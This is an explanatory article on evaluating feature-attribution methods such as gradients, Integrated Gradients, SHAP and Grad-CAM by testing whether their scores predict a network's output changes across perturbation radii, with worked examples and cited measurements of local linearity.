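# Evaluating feature-attribution methods against a network's actual local behaviour across perturbation radii

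## What feature attributions are and how a local test of them works

A feature-attribution method explains a single output of a trained machine-learning model by scoring each part of the input for its influence on that output. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and the scores form a heatmap. For a credit model, they are entries such as income and existing debt, and the scores form a ranked list. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, which often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six of them on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same ordering of features, and 0 means no relation).

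People use the scores as evidence of why a model produced an output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence and a developer looking for the spurious feature behind an error. United States law requires a lender who refuses credit to state the principal reasons, and a US bank has proposed a procedure that picks those reasons by attribution score. If the scores misdescribe the model, the applicant gets a false reason and the developer fixes the wrong thing.

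One way to check the scores is to treat them as predictions. If a pixel has a large score, changing it should change the output a lot, and anyone who can run the network can test this.

### The network as a function

In a local test, a trained network is a fixed function f that takes a list of d numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), called features, and returns one number f(x). For a regression model, f(x) is the predicted value. A classifier has one output per class, so the tester must pick a class and then use either its logit (the raw score) or its probability, which the network computes by rescaling all the logits to be positive and add up to one. The choice matters because a class's probability can rise while its logit stays the same, if the logits of other classes fall. The class stays fixed throughout the test, as Shanklin and colleagues specify. If the network labels a photograph "gazelle" and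 an altered copy something else, f is still the gazelle output for both.

An attribution is a vector φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d) that gives each feature a score for one output at one input x. Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of features. Common choices are a black image and the average of the data.

### The main methods

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the partial derivatives of f with respect to each feature. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified it as the best linear approximation of the class score close to the image. Their heatmaps use absolute values, which don't show whether raising a pixel's value raises or lowers the score, so a test of predicted changes needs the signed gradient.

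Gradient × Input multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's value. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) show how this differs from using the gradient alone. Their example models future capital as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where someone has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The gradient ranks the second investment higher because an extra dollar there returns about ten times as much. Gradient × Input ranks the first higher because it contributes $105,000 to the final sum, while the second contributes $10,000.

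SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues introduced it in *SmoothGrad* (2017) after finding that a pixel's partial derivatives can differ sharply between two images that look identical to a person. They found that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and that using more than about 50 copies made little difference.

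Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the feature's change from its baseline value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed it so that the scores add up exactly to f(x) minus the output at the baseline, a property they call completeness. The gradient lacks this property, and can be close to zero for an important feature if the output has levelled off. For f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), an example from Sarpong and Commey, the output rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1, but the gradient at 1 is 0.034.

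Occlusion measures how far the output falls when part of the input is covered. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to find which parts of a scene affect an image classifier's output. In later versions, the tester replaces one feature at a time with the baseline value. The size of the patch affects the result. In a demonstration by Ancona and colleagues, the map focused on the main subject of the picture only with the larger patches.

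LIME explains a network's output on one input by fitting a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of that input. It makes each copy by switching off a random group of words or image patches, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the input. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) requires such an explanation to match the original model's behaviour near the input, which it calls local fidelity.

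SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in the expected output, and averages these credits over every order in which the features could appear. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that, within a broad class of additive methods, only these scores have three properties they consider desirable, including that the scores add up to the output. With d features, an exact calculation covers 2^d combinations, so most implementations use sampling when there are more than about twenty features.

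Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM are mainly tools for making heatmaps. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values as it passes back through the network's ReLU units (a ReLU outputs max(0, z)), which gives sharp, detailed pictures. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the second method, which works at the last layer that still has a spatial grid. It weights each of that layer's channels by the average gradient of the class score, adds the channels up, keeps the positive part and enlarges the coarse result (14 × 14 cells in one common network) to the size of the image. Neither method gives scores in units of output, and *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) leaves both out of its account of attribution methods as local fits to the network.

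### Faithful maps and plausible maps

An attribution can be good in two separate senses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They warn against confusing the two, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people have no reason to doubt it.

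Guided Backpropagation produces maps that trace the outlines of objects crisply, but Selvaraju and colleagues observed that on a picture of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" look almost the same. Sarpong and Commey also report that when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's weights with random values, its Guided Backpropagation maps looked much as before. Maps that hardly depend on the weights are poor evidence of what the network learned.

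An attribution map can also look implausible and still be accurate. Gradient maps of image classifiers look speckled, and Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the network may really depend on those scattered pixels. Lacking a ground truth to check this, they compared methods on 200 random images by whether the highlights fell on the object. Ancona and colleagues object to this kind of judgement because people favour maps that match their expectations over methods that may be closer to the network. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) goes further and argues that the implausible explanations are the really useful ones. That is too strong as a general rule, but it fits debugging, where the developer is looking for features nobody expected the network to use.

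Attribution methods can't be graded against human-labelled true attributions, as a classifier is graded against labels, because no annotator can see which pixels the network uses. A person can draw a box around the butterfly in a photograph, but the box only records where the butterfly is. The network may also be using the leaf it sits on, as Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in one of their examples.

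A deeper difficulty is that there may be no single true attribution, even when the function is completely known. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of ½ with the baseline (0, 0), but gives the first feature 0 and the second 1 with the baseline (1, 0). Both calculations are correct, and they differ because each attributes the change in output from a different baseline.

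Researchers can get round this by designing tests in which the relevant features are known. *AttributionLab* (2023) sets up a controlled environment and scores attribution maps against the known features by precision and recall. Another approach plants a word in the training texts, confirms that the model relies on it, and checks whether a method ranks it near the top. These tests are valuable, but applying their results to an ordinary network trained on ordinary data requires an assumption that nobody can check directly.

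"Faithful" can mean different things. Shanklin and colleagues showed that any two of three published measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A test therefore has to define what the scores mean.

### The test, one pass at a time

The local test treats the scores as a prediction of how the output will change when the input changes. Nobody knows the true attribution at x, but running the network once on any nearby input gives the true output there. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, based their measure on comparing the change an attribution implies with the change that actually occurs.

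The function x₁x₂ is small enough to follow by hand. At (1, 1) its output is 1 and its gradient is (1, 1), and the gradient is the attribution on trial. One pass goes like this:

1. Choose a radius, say 0.1 as the most that any feature may move, and draw a random perturbation δ within it. Suppose the draw is δ = (−0.1, 0.05).
2. Compute the predicted change φᵀδ, which multiplies each score by the movement of its feature and adds the results. Here it is −0.1 + 0.05 = −0.05.
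3. Run the function at x + δ. The output is 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, so the actual change is −0.055.
4. Compare the two. The prediction is off by 0.005, about 9 percent of the actual change.

The tester repeats this for many draws at the same radius and combines the gaps into a score, such as their mean square, then does the same at larger radii. Making the earlier perturbation ten times larger gives δ = (−1, 0.5), for which the predicted change is −0.5 and the actual change is −1. The error is a hundred times larger than before and is now half of the actual change.

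For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, δ has 150,528 entries, but the steps are the same. The test needs no labels or human judges. Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on empirical evaluation because they could not distinguish errors of the model from errors of the attribution method. This test avoids part of this problem because it compares the attribution with the model's actual behaviour, even when that behaviour is odd. If a network reacts absurdly to a patch of sky, a faithful attribution should predict that reaction.

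The local test adds the assumption that attribution scores should predict how the output responds to small changes in the input. Integrated Gradients divides up the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at a baseline, and its designers did not claim that it predicts the effect of a slight change. A poor result in the local test means that the scores are a bad guide to nearby outputs, but they may still divide the total difference correctly.

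### Why one radius is not enough

Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-feature network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to show a weakness of gradients. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the feature a score of 1, or ½ per unit of distance from the baseline. The table shows both values as the input moves from 2 back towards 0.

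| Size of the step down from x = 2 | Actual change | Predicted from the gradient | Predicted from Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 1.5 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 2.0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

For downward steps of up to 1, the gradient is exactly right and Integrated Gradients is wrong. Integrated Gradients becomes more accurate than the gradient beyond a step of 4/3, and at a step of 2 it is exactly right and the gradient is wrong. Someone who tested only at 0.5 would therefore conclude that the gradient is the better method, and someone who tested only at 2 would conclude the opposite, with the preferred method scoring perfectly in each case. For upward steps from 2, the output never changes, so the gradient is more accurate at every step size.

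Trained networks show the same kind of reversal. Ancona and colleagues blanked out pixels in an image of a zero given to a handwritten-digit classifier, one at a time in the order each method ranked them. The output changed faster under occlusion's ranking at first, but faster under the Integrated Gradients ranking after about 20 pixels. Integrated Gradients had given high scores to pixels in the empty middle of the zero, where no single pixel matters much but many together do.

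Testing only at a large radius can also give misleading results. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that heavily altered images can look unnatural, and that the network's output may then drop simply because its training data contained nothing like them. So the tester starts with perturbations small enough to leave the input recognisable, then increases the radius, plotting agreement against radius with one line for each method.

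## Turning attribution scores into a predicted change in output

Before comparing an attribution with the network's behaviour, a tester has to calculate the change in output that the scores predict for a given perturbation. For some methods this takes one multiplication. Other methods give scores in different units, which the tester must convert first, and some common heatmaps don't predict any particular change. Mistakes are easy to miss because the software returns a number even when the calculation is invalid.

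### A function with a kink

The following function is small enough to work out by hand, and it bends at a threshold as a ReLU network does:

f(x₁, x₂) = 4·max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + x₂

The input is x = (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The feature x₁ has no effect below 0.5 and a slope of 4 above it, while x₂ has a slope of 1 everywhere. The output is 3 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

The gradient at the input is (4, 1). Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the line from the baseline to the input. For x₁, the slope is 0 on the first half of the line and 4 on the second half, so the average is 2. For x₂, the average is 1. Both features are 1 away from their baseline values, so the scores are (2, 1), which add up to the output of 3.

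| Perturbation | Actual change | Predicted from the gradient | Predicted from Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower x₁ by 0.25 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Lower x₁ by 1 | −2 | −4 | −2 |

The gradient gives the exact change in output for the small step, which stays above the threshold, while Integrated Gradients gives the exact change for the step that takes x₁ to its baseline.

### Slopes and contributions

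Ancona and colleagues divide attribution methods into local and global ones. A local attribution describes how the output responds to infinitesimal changes in the input, and a global attribution describes each feature's effect relative to a baseline. These names can be confusing because other researchers use them differently. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) calls an attribution local if it concerns one input and global if it concerns a whole dataset. "Slope" and "contribution" are clearer names for Ancona and colleagues' two categories.

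A slope is an amount of output per unit of input. The gradient and SmoothGrad give slopes, which can go straight into φᵀδ. A contribution is an amount of output. Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input, occlusion and SHAP all give contributions, and the tester turns each one into a slope by dividing it by the feature's distance from the baseline:

φᵢ = cᵢ / (xᵢ − bᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the contribution of feature i and bᵢ is its baseline value. In the earlier investment example, dividing the contributions of $105,000 and $10,000 by the amounts invested gives the slopes of 1.05 and 10. Without this division, the predicted gain from one more dollar in the first investment would be $105,000 instead of $1.05.

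When every feature is at a distance of 1 from its baseline, as in the function above, the division changes nothing. It matters at the input (2, 1), where the output is 7 and Integrated Gradients gives (6, 1), so the slope for x₁ is 6 / 2 = 3. Lowering x₁ by 0.25 changes the output by −1. The predicted change is −0.75 with the division and −1.5 without it.

The division gives an average slope. Ancona and colleagues show that, with a baseline of zero, both Integrated Gradients and occlusion equal the input multiplied by an average of the partial derivative. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative as all the features move together, while occlusion averages it as one feature moves alone. DeepLIFT is a faster relative of Integrated Gradients that compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021)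 describes DeepLIFT's ratio of contribution to distance as similar to a partial derivative, but defined over finite differences. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) adds that the ratio approximates the derivative when the baseline is close to the input.

Using an average slope to predict the effect of a small step assumes that the output changes in proportion to the distance covered, which is not true here because of the kink at 0.5. Relatedly, Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing local and global attributions separately because they capture different things. Converting the scores makes it possible to test both kinds on the same perturbations, but only as predictions of the change in output.

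Dividing a Gradient × Input score by the input gives back the gradient, so with a zero baseline Gradient × Input and the plain gradient make identical predictions. A benchmark that ranks one above the other has probably skipped this conversion. As contributions, though, Gradient × Input scores may not add up to the output. At (1, 1) they are (4, 1), which sum to 5, but the output is 3. Above the threshold, the first term of the function equals 4x₁ − 2, and no feature's score includes the −2. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which describes DeepLIFT, makes the same point with a threshold at 10. Just above that threshold, Gradient × Input assigns slightly more than 10 to the feature and −10 to the constant term, although the output is barely above zero.

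Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, does the same conversion by dividing the perturbation, instead of the score, by the difference between the input and the baseline. The result is the fraction of the way from the input to the baseline. Lowering x₁ from 2 to 1.75 covers an eighth of the distance, and an eighth of the contribution of 6 is 0.75, as before. The user sets a flag to specify whether the scores are slopes or contributions. Captum also subtracts its perturbations from the input and measures the fall in output, as Yeh and colleagues do. This reverses the sign of both the predicted and the actual change, so the error is the same.

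### When the distance from the baseline is zero

The division fails for any feature that already has its baseline value. Suppose the baseline for the input (1, 1) is (0, 1) instead of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients then gives x₂ a score of 0, because x₂ doesn't change along the line, and the slope is 0 / 0. Captum replaces the zero denominator with 1, so the predicted change is 0 for any perturbation of x₂, even though lowering x₂ by 0.25 lowers the output by 0.25.

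Dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives no slope when that distance is zero, which is common in practice. With a black baseline, it happens for the whole background of a white digit on black. Small distances also cause trouble, because dividing by them magnifies any numerical error in the score. If the score is off by 0.01 and the distance is 0.02, the slope is off by 0.5.

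For Integrated Gradients, the simple remedy is to leave out the final multiplication by the distance, an option described in Captum's *Infidelity* documentation. This gives the average slope directly, which for x₂ is 1, the right answer. Occlusion has no such remedy, since replacing a value with itself reveals nothing about the network. The tester has to choose another baseline, which moves the problem to features that equal the new baseline. Ancona and colleagues scaled their digit images from −1 for the background to 1 for the strokes and used a baseline of 0, so their black pixels had a distance to divide by but a mid-grey pixel would not. They point out that any baseline is also a valid input value, so nothing distinguishes a missing feature from one that happens to have that value.

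Yeh and colleagues avoid the division when their perturbations only switch features to the baseline. They record each perturbation as a list of ones and zeros, and the predicted fall in output is the sum of the contributions of the features switched off. If the baseline is black, switching off a black pixel adds nothing to the prediction, which is correct because the input hasn't changed. This approach doesn't help with random noise, because noise changes the black pixels.

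When SHAP averages over many baselines, there is no single distance to divide the score by. Suppose half the reference inputs have x₁ = 0 and half have x₁ = 2, and that at x₁ = 1 the feature's contribution is 2 relative to the first group and −4 relative to the second. The SHAP score is then −1. The average reference value is 1, the same as the input, so dividing by the distance from the average would mean dividing by zero. Dividing each group's contribution by its own signed distance from the input gives slopes of 2 and 4, which average 3. The tester therefore needs either the contributions relative to each reference input or SHAP scores computed with a single baseline.

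### Heatmaps that give no signed prediction

Taking absolute values removes information about direction. If the function above ended in − x₂ instead of + x₂, its gradient would be (4, −1) and the absolute values would be (4, 1). Lowering x₂ by 0.25 would raise the output by 0.25, but the absolute scores predict a fall of the same size. Many researchers define saliency as the absolute gradient, including Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, which compares 13 attribution methods on eight image networks. This can be sensible when the aim is to locate features. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses absolute values for gradient methods because their results consistently depended on it.

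A Grad-CAM map alone cannot predict the effect of changing a pixel, because it combines the channels of a late layer and does not show how those channels respond to the pixel. Captum's documentation nevertheless lists Grad-CAM among the local methods, so a user who follows it will multiply the map by the perturbation and get a score. A poor score is weak evidence that Grad-CAM finds the wrong region.

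Most heatmaps show one value per pixel, but for a colour image the network receives three. Ancona and colleagues add up the scores of the three channels. They do the same for the components of a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside a text model. Adding the scores is correct for their test, which sets all the channels or components to zero together, but it fails when noise changes the channels separately. If a pixel has slopes of 3 for red and −3 for green, the sum is zero, but raising red by 0.1 and lowering green by 0.1 raises the output by 0.6. Gevaert and colleagues average the channels instead, which also divides the total by three. It is safest to keep the separate scores for the test and combine them only for display.

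### The fitted scale factor β

Some maps have signs but no meaningful scale. Guided Backpropagation is one, since it discards part of the gradient on the way back. To compare such maps with others, testers often multiply all of a method's predictions by one number, β, chosen to bring them as close as possible to the actual changes. If p is the predicted change and a is the actual change, then

β = mean(p·a) / mean(p²)

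which is the slope of the least-squares line through the origin. Yeh and colleagues mention in an appendix that they perform "optimal scaling" before calculating infidelity, the mean squared difference between predicted and actual changes. Another library, InterpretDL, notes that the formula comes from their code and not from the paper. Gevaert and colleagues write β into the definition of infidelity, while Captum leaves it off by default. Two published infidelity values may therefore differ simply because only one of them includes it.

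Fitting β can reduce the average error while making an individual prediction worse. For the function with the kink, lowering x₁ by 0.25 from the input (1, 1) changes the output by −1, and lowering x₂ by 0.25 instead changes it by −0.25. Integrated Gradients predicts −0.5 and −0.25. The β that minimises the mean squared error over these two perturbations is 1.8, which turns the predictions into −0.9 and −0.45. The error falls from 0.125 to 0.025, but the prediction for x₂, which was exact, is now almost twice the true change.

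Scaling can hide much worse faults. Because β may be negative, an attribution with every sign reversed gets the same score as the original, so (−4, −1) does as well as (4, 1). Nor can any attribution do worse than predicting no change at all, since β can shrink its predictions towards zero. If the tester fits β again at each radius, errors that grow with the radius disappear too. For the steps in the table above, the gradient needs a β of 1 when x₁ falls by 0.25 and a β of 0.5 when x₁ falls by 1. After scaling it looks perfect at both, and the evidence that it overshoots by a factor of two is gone. (With only one perturbation, scaling makes every nonzero prediction perfect.)

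β also can't stand in for the unit conversion, because it multiplies all the features by the same number. No single factor turns the contributions of $105,000 and $10,000 into slopes of 1.05 and 10. For methods that yield proper slopes, the error without β is the more informative figure. Where a method needs β, its value at each radius should appear beside the score.

### Logit or probability

The predicted change also depends on which output the tester chooses to explain, and both the logit and the probability have drawbacks. Sarpong and Commey define f as the logit, as do Gevaert and colleagues. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) argue for the probability in most cases.

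Probabilities cause trouble because they saturate. When a class has probability p, a small rise in its logit raises the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but almost zero when p is close to 1. Suppose the function above is the logit of one class and the only other class has a fixed logit of −7. At (1, 1) the logits are 3 and −7, and the probability of the first class is about 0.99995. Lowering x₁ by 0.25 lowers its logit by 1, exactly as the gradient predicts. The probability falls by 0.000078, while the gradient of the probability predicts a fall of 0.000045, which is 42 percent too small. This error comes from the curvature of the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities.

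This error is tiny in absolute terms, but so is the error of an attribution that scores every feature zero. Testing on the probabilities of confident predictions can therefore make all methods look almost perfect.

Logits have a different weakness. Lerma and Lucas point out that adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if the amount depends on the input. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities near an input but have very different logit gradients. If the other class's logit were x₂ − 8 instead of −7, a score of 1 for x₂ would still be correct for the explained class's logit, but lowering x₂ would lower both logits equally and leave the probabilities unchanged.

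Advice conflicts on whether to use logits or probabilities with each method. Lerma and Lucas suggest logits for Grad-CAM, because its gradients vanish at saturation, and probabilities for methods that collect gradients along a path, such as Integrated Gradients. The backdoor-based benchmark found roughly the reverse: Grad-CAM and related methods did better on probabilities, and path methods did better on logits. Lerma and Lucas argue mainly from the mathematics of the softmax, and the benchmark measures performance on particular tasks, so neither settles which output to use in a local test.

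The difference between the logits of the chosen class and the highest-scoring other class is a reasonable compromise. Anything added to both logits cancels out, and the difference doesn't saturate. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) lends this some support by showing that, before negative values are removed, Grad-CAM's map for a probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the class's logit map and those of the other classes. Lerma and Lucas propose the logarithm of the probability as a third option, but its slope with respect to the class's own logit is 1 − p, which also approaches zero when the network is confident in that class.

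The attribution and the actual change must use the same output. The benchmarking library attribench computes infidelity separately for each choice of output. In the two-class example with the fixed logit of −7, using the probability's gradient to predict changes in the logit would give predictions about 22,000 times too small. A fitted β would correct their scale, so the test would show no sign of the mistake.

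## How the network actually responds near an input

Running the network on x and x + δ gives the actual change, f(x + δ) − f(x), without any theory. Theory helps explain how that change depends on the perturbation radius, and this dependence limits how well any fixed set of attribution scores can predict the change.

### The Taylor expansion

If f is smooth, the change is a sum of terms that grow at different rates:

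f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∇f(x)ᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ + …

The first term is the gradient's predicted change, which doubles when the perturbation doubles, while the second term quadruples. H in the second term is the Hessian, a d × d table of second derivatives. Its diagonal entries measure how fast a feature's slope changes as that feature moves, and its off-diagonal entries measure how fast the slope changes as another feature moves. The dots stand for higher-order terms, which are even smaller near x but grow faster.

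For the earlier function x₁x₂, each feature's slope is the other feature's value, so the second-order term is δ₁δ₂ and there are no higher terms. The gradient's entire error in the earlier test at (1, 1) was therefore δ₁δ₂. This error was a tenth the size of the first-order term for the perturbation (−0.1, 0.05), and as large as the first-order term when the perturbation was ten times larger.

In general, the gradient's error is at most ½Mr², where r is the Euclidean length of δ and M is the largest curvature in any direction between x and x + δ. As a share of the predicted change, the error usually grows in proportion to r, except in directions where the first-order term is zero. For example, the gradient of x₁x₂ predicts no change for δ = (0.1, −0.1), but the output falls by 0.01. The gradient misses the whole change in that direction at every radius.

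Other scores can't remove the second-order error either. Reversing δ flips the sign of every linear prediction but leaves δᵀHδ unchanged. From (1, 1), the perturbation (−1, 0.5) changes the output by −1, and the opposite perturbation changes it by 0. An attribution that predicts −0.5 for the first must predict 0.5 for the second. Both predictions are off by 0.5, and no other linear prediction has a lower mean squared error on the pair. Therefore, if a test draws δ and −δ equally often, no linear attribution can have an infidelity below the mean square of the even-order terms. A slope other than the gradient can, however, account for part of the odd-order terms.

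### Linear regions

A ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, returning zero. As long as no unit switches, a ReLU network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, and these steps combine into one linear function. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) works through a small example by setting the weights of the inactive units to zero and multiplying the remaining matrices. The inputs that share one pattern of on and off units form a linear region with flat sides. Within that region, the gradient exactly predicts how the output changes.

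The activations also give the distance to the nearest side. Each hidden unit j receives a number z_j and switches when z_j crosses zero. Inside the region, z_j is a linear function of the input, so the distance from x to the hyperplane where this function is zero is |z_j| / ‖∇z_j‖, where ‖∇z_j‖ is the length of the gradient. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, prove that the smallest of these distances over all hidden units is the distance from x to the edge of its region.

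In the earlier function 4·max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + x₂, the only unit has z = x₁ − 0.5. At (1, 1), z is 0.5 and its gradient has length 1, so the boundary is 0.5/1 = 0.5 away in Euclidean distance. If the radius instead limits how far each feature may move, z is divided by the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. For a unit with z = 0.3 and gradient (3, 4), the boundary is 0.3/5 = 0.06 away in Euclidean distance and 0.3/7 ≈ 0.043 away under the per-feature limit.

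The Taylor picture needs changing for such a network. The Hessian is zero inside each region and undefined on the boundaries, where the slope jumps, so all the curvature sits at the boundaries. Software that computes the Hessian at x will return zero, which wrongly suggests that the gradient is accurate at any radius. A formula that works for both smooth and ReLU networks uses the gradient along the whole path:

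f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + tδ)ᵀδ dt

The actual change is thus the average slope between x and x + δ, times the distance moved. In the function above, as x₁ falls from 1 towards 0, the gradient's error is zero for steps up to 0.5, then grows by 4 per unit of further movement.

An input can also lie exactly on a boundary. Sattelberg and colleagues describe a two-input network that detects whether its inputs differ, and one boundary passes through two of its four training points. The slope is 1 on one side and −1 on the other. Software returns a single gradient there, which has the wrong sign for half of all perturbations.

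Many current networks have no linear regions. GELU, a common activation function, is a rounded version of ReLU, so its slope changes continuously. Attention layers multiply weights computed from the input by other quantities computed from the input, and this product is curved even if every activation is a ReLU. In these networks, the gradient's error starts at the smallest step and grows smoothly with step size.

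### The size of the regions

Lee and colleagues measured the distance from each of 10,000 MNIST test images of handwritten digits to the nearest boundary in a fully connected ReLU network with 98 percent accuracy. The median distance was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the median corresponds to changing a single pixel by 0.15 gray levels on the usual 0–255 scale. No two test images shared a region.

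These regions are thin, but they extend far in some directions. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units. For each of 1,000 test images, they searched the image's region for the input that the network would most confidently classify as each of the ten digits, then measured the distance from the image to the farthest of these inputs. The distance averaged 26, in an input space that measures 56 from corner to corner. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values during training, reduced the average to 15. The two studies used different networks and perhaps different pixel scales, but those differences can't plausibly explain the gap between 0.0006 and 26.

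Crossing a boundary also tends to change the gradient only slightly. Zhang and Wu moved up to 0.2 away from each test image in 100 random directions, chosen so that the gradient predicted no change in any class score. The gradients in the regions they crossed were very similar to the original one. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) likewise reports that, for networks trained on small colour photographs, the linear approximation stayed good well beyond the region around the input. The distance to the nearest boundary is therefore a guaranteed minimum for how far the gradient stays useful, but a poor estimate of the actual limit.

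It is less clear whether the regions are larger near real data. *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) calculated an upper limit on the number of regions within 0.4 of training, test and random images. The limit was higher around training images than around random ones, suggesting smaller regions there. But Zhang and Wu cite earlier work by Novak and colleagues in which regions were larger on the data than away from it. Zhu and colleagues' result is weak evidence about full-sized networks because they used 6 × 6 pixel images and counted units that might switch instead of regions that exist.

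### How far the gradient predicts in realistic image networks

Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) report the best measurements in *How Local Is Local Enough?*. They perturbed 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, each in 2,048 random directions at 17 sizes. They tracked the embedding, the list of several hundred or more numbers that a network computes to represent an image, rather than a class score. At each perturbation size, they compared the embedding's actual change with the change predicted from its partial derivatives.

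The departure scale is the smallest perturbation at which the prediction's error exceeds a set tolerance. With a 10 percent tolerance, this means that the average squared length of the movement is more than about 10 percent off, or that the average cosine between the actual and predicted movements is below 0.9. The table gives the median departure scale in gray levels, as a root-mean-square change per pixel value.

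| Network | Main components | 10 percent tolerance | 50 percent tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutions, ReLU | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutions, GELU | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| ViT-S/16 | Attention, GELU | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Attention, trained on captioned images | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | Attention, trained without labels | 0.31 | 1.23 |

These distances are tiny. Rounding a photograph to whole gray levels for storage already introduces an error of about 0.29. The first three networks have almost the same departure scale, although only ResNet-50 has exactly linear regions. At radii a tester can use, it seems to matter little whether the curvature is smooth or comes from many small kinks.

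When a photograph is perturbed in a random direction past the departure scale, the embedding at first moves farther than predicted. The ratio of squared movement to the prediction peaks at between 1.3 (ResNet-50) and 8 (CLIP), for perturbations of 0.66 to 3.7 gray levels. Beyond 4 to 20 gray levels, the movement falls below the prediction. Szymkowiak and colleagues traced both effects to the slopes along the path. The slopes get steeper away from the photograph, which increases the movement, but they also keep changing direction, so later movements increasingly cancel earlier ones.

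There are also many input directions in which the partial derivatives predict that the embedding won't move. For ResNet-50, these directions make up at least 98.6 percent of the input's dimensions. But a perturbation of around one gray level in these directions moves the embedding about as much as the derivatives predict for a typical random direction.

A class logit is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, so errors in the entries may partly cancel or add up, and the logit's departure scale could be longer or shorter than the embedding's. Szymkowiak and colleagues provide more direct evidence from ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images that moves every pixel value by 0.357 gray levels according to the sign of a gradient. With ODIN's settings, the score it differentiates is almost exactly the top logit minus the average logit, divided by a constant. Even with this small step,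 the gradient typically overestimated how much the score would change. Across four classifiers and two sets of images, the median actual change was 31 to 64 percent of the predicted one, though the predicted sign was right at least 97.8 percent of the time.

DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters a classifier's label, fails in a similar way. The method's first step would always change the label if the network were linear, but it did so for only 8.5 to 39.4 percent of images. Both methods move in directions to which the network is unusually sensitive, and linearity breaks down at smaller distances in these directions than in random ones.

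### How training changes local linearity

The networks differ greatly before training. At 10 percent tolerance, Szymkowiak and colleagues found median departure scales of 0.26 gray levels for ResNet-50, 6.9 for ViT-S/16 and 13.2 for ConvNeXt-T. Training reduced all three to between 0.12 and 0.16. In a ConvNeXt-T they tracked during training, the departure scale fell to 1.4 gray levels after one pass through the data and to 0.17 after 128 passes. A benchmark tried out on a randomly initialised network may therefore show the gradient succeeding at radii where it fails on the trained network.

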